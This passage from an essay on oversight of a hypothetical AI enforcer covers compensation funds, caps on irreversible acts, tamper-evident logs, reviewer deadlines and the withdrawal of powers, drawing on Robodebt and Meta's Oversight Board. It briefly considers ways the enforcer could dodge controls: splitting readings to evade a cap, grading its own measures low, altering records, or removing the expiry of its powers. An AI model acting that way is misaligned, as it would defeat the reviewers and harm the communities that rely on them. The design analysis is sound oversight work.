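It is dangerous to assume that an AI enforcer's errors are independent of one another. Horizon's victims suffered from faults in a single system, and Robodebt's from a single wrong formula. If the enforcer had a similar flaw, 80 of the 100 laboratories might be innocent, and the fund would owe 4,800 units. The communities would therefore have to promise in advance to contribute more if the fund ran out. American nuclear power companies have a similar duty. Each must insure its own plant, and all must contribute if an accident anywhere costs more than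 the insurance covers. When the Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in 1979, insurers immediately gave families who had left the area money for living expenses and asked them only to return what they did not use.

Payment on time is valuable even if it doesn't restrain the enforcer. It probably doesn't, since an AI enforcer has no savings and loses nothing when the fund pays. The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that damages don't reliably restrain even governments, because governments respond to votes and can pass the cost on to taxpayers. The designers could instead make the enforcer count every victim's full loss, including the 40 units that no payment replaces, when it decides what to do. An enforcer that did this accurately would be careful without having to pay damages.

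The bill could still influence the people behind the enforcer. If every community had to contribute after a wrongful demolition, each would have a reason to ask what went wrong and vote for stricter rules. But each would also have a reason to want the reviewer to find the owners guilty. The fund should therefore be separate from the reviewer's budget, and the communities that pay into it should not choose who hears the claims.

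The founders might also suspend the enforcer's power to act irreversibly whenever the fund is empty. This would stop a faulty enforcer after its first few dozen mistakes, sooner than anyone stopped Horizon. But a real plague might break out during the suspension, so the enforcer would need a way to ask the reviewer for permission to act irreversibly in a single case.

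## What an appeal can still do against a fast enforcer

An appeal can still win money for a loss that nobody can undo, but a claims office could award that without a reviewer. Marshall (2011), who compares the right to appeal across legal systems, thinks that correcting errors serves several distinct functions. Robertson (2013), in *The Right to Appeal*, adds that appeals promote legitimacy, respect for individual dignity and predictability as well as accuracy. Through an appeal, the owners of a demolished laboratory might still get an official finding that they were right, change how the enforcer reads a rule, expose bad evidence, or get the enforcer's powers reduced.

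### What is left to win

People already appeal against automated enforcement when social media companies remove their posts. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms on Instagram for an awareness campaign. Facebook, Instagram's owner, now called Meta, allowed nudity for this purpose, but its software missed the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese and removed the post. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions. Facebook then restored the post and argued that the case was moot.

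The Board decided the case even though Facebook had conceded. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the harm was irreversible because the post had been missing for the whole campaign. But the Board could still give the user a hearing and a full explanation, and Facebook had committed to treating identical posts in similar contexts the same way. The Board would also lose its independence if the company could end a review by conceding.

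An official finding of innocence could matter as much to the laboratory's staff as it did to Salah Idris, because few employers would hire people suspected of making a plague. But a finding helps only if other people trust the reviewer. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people accept an AI's authority when they recognise its rules, can follow its reasons and have a real chance to challenge it, and that accuracy alone is not enough. He adds that court-like procedures can make a company's decisions more acceptable without justifying its power to make them. An appeal that changed only how people felt about losing could therefore help the enforcer more than the appellant.

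An appeal can also correct a rule for later cases, but the enforcer may ignore the correction. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on Australia's appeals tribunal, ruled that Robodebt's method of averaging yearly income could not prove a welfare debt. The responsible department did not appeal. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the later public inquiry, the head of the department's appeals branch accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting Carney was right. Yet the department kept using the method for another 32 months.

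Others reached the same conclusion as Carney. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal found averaged debts unproven in 431 cases. In another 114 it accepted averaging, but the inquiry found that those rulings had not considered the relevant law. Hearings at this level were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. A further appeal would have made the dispute public, so the department could protect its method by accepting each defeat. People who won their appeals escaped their debts, but their wins did not help people who had not appealed.

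An AI enforcer could do the same, conceding every case it lost and continuing to apply the same reading in others. To prevent this, a ruling would have to bind the enforcer in every case that used that reading, and the reviewer would have to publish the ruling. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level rulings that involve significant conclusions of law and bringing important ones to the attention of senior officials.

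Corrections can be incomplete even when a company tries to make them. A February 2021 update to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) reports that the company had started to make sure identical posts stayed up. The company also improved its software, which in four weeks of 2023 sent about 1,000 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. But in late 2024 Meta wrongly removed 15 more breast cancer posts by users in 11 countries, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025). The exception the Board had applied four years earlier clearly covered all 15 posts, though 15 mistakes are little evidence of the overall error rate on such a large platform.

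The Oversight Board had also recommended regular audits of automated removals and a right to human review. The Board says Meta never addressed the audits, and Meta declined to guarantee human review. A reviewer who can only recommend limits depends on the enforcer to adopt them. Governments can also be slow to act on recommendations. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* includes a complaint by the welfare group ACOSS that Australia had not yet carried out all of the Royal Commission's recommendations.

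An appeal exposes bad evidence only if the reviewer names the error. If the delivery note proves that a supplier mislabelled one shipment, the enforcer should re-examine every finding that relied on that supplier's labels. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight AI models as judges in cases where a lawyer's material contained a planted error. The models adopted the error in 2.9 percent of rulings (111 of 3,832), but they openly corrected it in only 9 percent, or 25 percent when their instructions stated the obligation to do so. A judge who silently disregards a false document may reach the right result for one laboratory, but the enforcer can go on using the document against others.

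The losers have most reason to value the results of an appeal that still affect their own lives. For the laboratory's staff, those are the finding of innocence and the payment that depends on it. The growers could breed another plant, so they would gain from a better interpretation of "likely to spread". The settlement's residents would still live under the same enforcer wherever it had moved them, so they would benefit from limits on its powers. Otherwise, better rules and evidence mainly help other people, so it would be unfair to make the losers pay for the appeal. All the communities under the common rules should share the cost.

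### The same mistake 1,500 times

Human officials who misread a rule usually misread it in different ways. An AI enforcer would apply one reading everywhere, and somebody has to choose that reading even when the rule looks exact. Baseball's rules define the strike zone as a space above home plate, but the automated system checks whether the ball crosses a flat rectangle in the middle of that space. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes this kind of difference between a clear rule and its automated enforcement as deliberate.

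Suppose the enforcer reads a ban on a pathogen as also covering the pathogen's harmless relatives, and acts irreversibly on this reading 50 times a day. If the reviewer takes 30 days to reach a first ruling, the enforcer will by then have carried out 50 × 30 = 1,500 wrongful acts. Even a ruling after three days would come after 150 of them.

The communities could instead allow the enforcer at most five irreversible acts under any reading that no reviewer has tested. At 50 a day, it would reach that limit in under two and a half hours. It could still seal the other 1,495 laboratories but not demolish them before the ruling, so the misreading would cause five irreversible wrongs instead of 1,500.

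The cap would also change who benefits from delay. Del Monte's plan and the White House ballroom both went ahead while judges considered whether to stop them. Under the cap, the enforcer would need a ruling before going further, so its supporters would want the reviewer to hurry.

But the cap would restrict the enforcer just as much when its reading was right. A group that knew the limit might build five decoys and hide its real weapon in a sixth laboratory, so the enforcer would need a way to ask the reviewer for urgent permission in a single case. The enforcer could also evade the cap by describing similar cases as different readings, since 300 readings with five acts each would again allow 1,500. The reviewer should therefore decide which readings are the same and limit the total number of acts under all untested readings. Even then, the cap would not prevent mistakes of fact, such as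 a mislabelled sample, once a reviewer had approved the reading.

Uniformity can make a mistake easier to correct after the ruling. The enforcer could apply the corrected reading everywhere at once, without retraining thousands of officials. It could also find and reopen every earlier case that depended on the mistake, if it had recorded which reading it used in each case.

### A record for every action

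*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews 63 public documents, mostly research papers, about AI agents that act on people's behalf. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use and 37 clearly described logs of its actions, but only two clearly described a way to repair an action, and only one a way for people to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo call the underlying problem the "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is most useful when nobody watches each step, but accountability then depends on records, checks and remedies that its makers have to build.

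The sample favoured detailed documents, one person did most of the coding, and a system may have safeguards that its makers have not published. Still, the gap is large, and the more useful part of the paper is its proposed remedy. Shi and DiFranzo want each consequential action to have an identifier that any affected person can cite, even someone who never used the agent. The identifier would lead to a record of who authorised the action, the policy applied, the supporting evidence, who would hear a challenge and the available remedies.

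When the enforcer is an AI, the record should also include how it interpreted the rule. A resident of the settlement who received a notice to move could then give the reviewer one reference number, and the reviewer could use it to find every other community that faced removal under the same interpretation of a boundary.

An enforcer might alter its records after a mistake. *Right to History* (2026) proposes giving people a complete record of what AI agents do on their behalf, in a log that accepts new entries and reveals any tampering with old ones. The reviewer should hold a copy of the enforcer's log, along with the physical samples.

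A good log can also give a false sense of accountability. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a company may point to detailed records even when nobody has the power to stop or repair anything. The log also records what the enforcer believed, so a forged shipping paper will look as authentic in it as a real one. A complete log would contain much private information about communities that the common rules are supposed to leave alone. Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing each person only what they need and keeping the data for a limited time. That would help, but someone would still have to hold the full log while an appeal was possible.

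### Grades, deadlines and an advocate

Shi and DiFranzo also argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. Under a graded system, the enforcer could lock a laboratory on its own finding, would need a reviewer's quick approval to remove equipment, and could demolish the building only after a full ruling, except in an emergency.

People would disagree about the grades. Waghmare and Sufi compared their reversibility labels for 481 software tools with grades based on the tools' own descriptions, and 118 differed. In 20 of these cases, their labels required a person's approval and the other grades did not. Their labels are drafts, so the comparison does not show which grade was right. But an enforcer that graded its own measures could choose the lower grade whenever there was doubt. The reviewer should set the grades, treat unfamiliar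 measures as irreversible, and raise a grade if undoing a measure turns out to be harder than expected. It should also grade a series of measures as a whole, because the enforcer could otherwise still empty the settlement by removing 50 people at a time.

Deadlines would keep a suspended case from dragging on. The short automatic suspension suggested earlier could last three days, and the reviewer would have to give a provisional ruling within that time. Similarly, the Royal Commission recommended that officials not pursue welfare debts that were still in dispute, unless the law expressly allowed it.

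If the reviewer misses the deadline, the suspension should continue, because on the earlier laboratory figures sealing does less expected harm than demolition. Ending it would let an enforcer defeat appeals by producing cases faster than anyone could hear them. A continued suspension still harms the innocent staff, whose cultures may die while they wait, and guilty people could delay enforcement by flooding the reviewer with appeals.

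Three days is also very little time for a farming community to find a lawyer and a plant scientist. A permanent advocate's office could receive every notice as soon as it was issued, file an appeal if the community could not, and have its own experts ready. It could also represent people with smaller stakes, such as farmers elsewhere who hoped to plant the crop.

But an advocate may not represent what the community wants. Some of the 2,000 residents might prefer to take the money and leave, while others would refuse any offer. An office that argues before the same reviewers every week may also avoid annoying them, and the enforcer could point to the advocate's presence as proof that the process was fair. The residents should therefore be able to replace the advocate with someone they choose. Until they have had time to decide, the advocate should only be able to ask for a delay, not to accept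 a settlement or give up a claim.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

If the enforcer takes 50 actions a day, everyone appeals, and a careful, full ruling takes 20 hours, the reviewers would need 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Provisional rulings of one hour each would need only seven people. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that human reviewers could meet a three-day deadline for provisional rulings, while full rulings would need an institution the size of a large court.

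Appeal bodies could save time by deciding questions that many cases share. If 1,500 cases depended on ten interpretations of the rules, they could hold ten thorough hearings on those and then examine the facts of each laboratory separately. But someone must have the job of finding the important questions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the head of the appeals branch had not read Carney's decision. She told the inquiry that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, which is about 33 each. They had other work, but a few of them could have searched for rulings that challenged the whole scheme.

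AI assistants could do that search and might also help check evidence. The low rate of adopted errors in the experiment with AI judges is encouraging, but *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* cautions that the models may have remembered the cases instead of checking the record. An enforcer's cases would be new, so the assistants could not rely on memory. An assistant built on the same model as the enforcer, or given the same files, might also repeat its mistakes. The assistant should therefore come from a different developer and be able to request its own samples.

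If a human reviewer relies on an AI's recommendation, the losing side can contest both the recommendation and the reviewer's use of it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that people can misuse even a good recommendation, so the losing side must understand how the reviewer used it. Reviewers should therefore explain in writing which evidence persuaded them and where they disagreed with the AI.

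The communities could test whether review had become a formality by secretly adding invented cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers approved 30 of 40 wrongful demolition orders, their approval of real orders would be weak evidence that those orders were correct. The test would take some of the reviewers' time, and they might learn to recognise the invented cases, but a high approval rate alone could result from either an excellent enforcer or inattentive reviewers.

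Reviewers also need secure jobs. In September 2017, after ruling against averaging five times that year, Carney learned by email that his time on the tribunal was over. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that anyone had tried to prevent scrutiny. Even so, a reviewer whose reappointment depends on the enforcer's supporters has a reason to be cautious about ruling against the enforcer, so a single long term would be safer.

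### Withdrawing the power to act

Repeated reversals are a reason to trust the enforcer less, so the communities could agree that it would lose the power to act irreversibly without permission if reviewers overturned too many of its findings. This rule would be unreliable with a small sample. Suppose the limit is three reversals in 20 findings, the reviewers are always right, and errors are independent. An enforcer that is wrong 5 percent of the time would reach the limit in about 8 percent of batches of 20. One that is wrong 20 percent of the time would stay below the limit in about 21 percent of them.

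A limit of 12 reversals in 100 findings would distinguish the two enforcers much better. The more accurate one would reach it less than 1 percent of the time, and the less accurate one would stay below it only about 1 percent of the time. The communities could collect this evidence without accepting 100 demolitions, because reviewers can overturn findings while the buildings are only sealed.

A more serious difficulty is that reviewers might uphold a bad finding because they believe the twelfth reversal would leave everyone exposed to the next plague. A separate office could keep the count secret from them. The enforcer could also keep its power to seal buildings and to ask for permission in emergencies, so that losing its authority would slow it down but still let it respond.

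Rost's doubt about formal overrides applies here too, since an enforcer that could overpower everyone might ignore the withdrawal. The designers could make its power to act irreversibly expire every month unless the reviewers renewed it. The reviewers could then end that power by doing nothing, without having to force the enforcer to give it up. But a war or an epidemic might keep the reviewers from meeting just when the communities needed protection, and the design would work only if the enforcer could not remove the expiry date itself.

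### The three cases under one procedure

The options can be combined into a single procedure:

1. The enforcer may take reversible measures at once. It gives the people affected and the advocate a numbered record of the action, the reading and the evidence.
2. Irreversible acts wait at least three days. An appeal extends the wait until the reviewer rules, and a missed deadline does not end it.
3. In an emergency the enforcer may act first, after preserving samples if it has time. It may do so no more than five times under an untested reading.
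4. The reviewer publishes its ruling, which binds the enforcer in later cases, reopens earlier ones that used the same reading and triggers payment.
5. Too many reversals suspend the enforcer's power to act irreversibly without permission.

In the laboratory case, the enforcer seals the building and the staff receive their record the same day. An hour-long provisional hearing is enough to keep the demolition on hold, and the reviewer's experts can then sample the freezer. If the staff are innocent, they lose about a month. But if the enforcer wrongly believes that someone will release the cultures at midnight, it may destroy them before anyone can object. The staff can still win a finding of innocence, payment and a correction to the evidence, but they can't get the cultures back. The same could happen to four other laboratories before the cap stopped the enforcer.

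The crop is a harder case because the dispute is about a forecast. The enforcer puts the seeds and files in custody, but testing whether the plant spreads may take several growing seasons, during which the growers lose customers and skills. Mistaken forecasts are also hard to discover, because nobody can observe that a plant is harmless while it stays locked away. The reviewer may therefore overturn few of these findings even if many are wrong, and the enforcer may keep its powers. Small trials in sealed greenhouses would reveal some of these mistakes, though a plant may behave differently in open fields.

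In the settlement case, nobody is in danger, so the residents stay at home until the reviewer has decided how to read the boundary. The procedure works best here if the reviewer decides correctly. If it wrongly agrees with the enforcer, the move goes ahead, and an older map showing the mistake may turn up ten years later. The reviewer could reopen the case, correct the boundary for other communities and order payment, but by then the school would have closed and many of the residents would have settled somewhere else.
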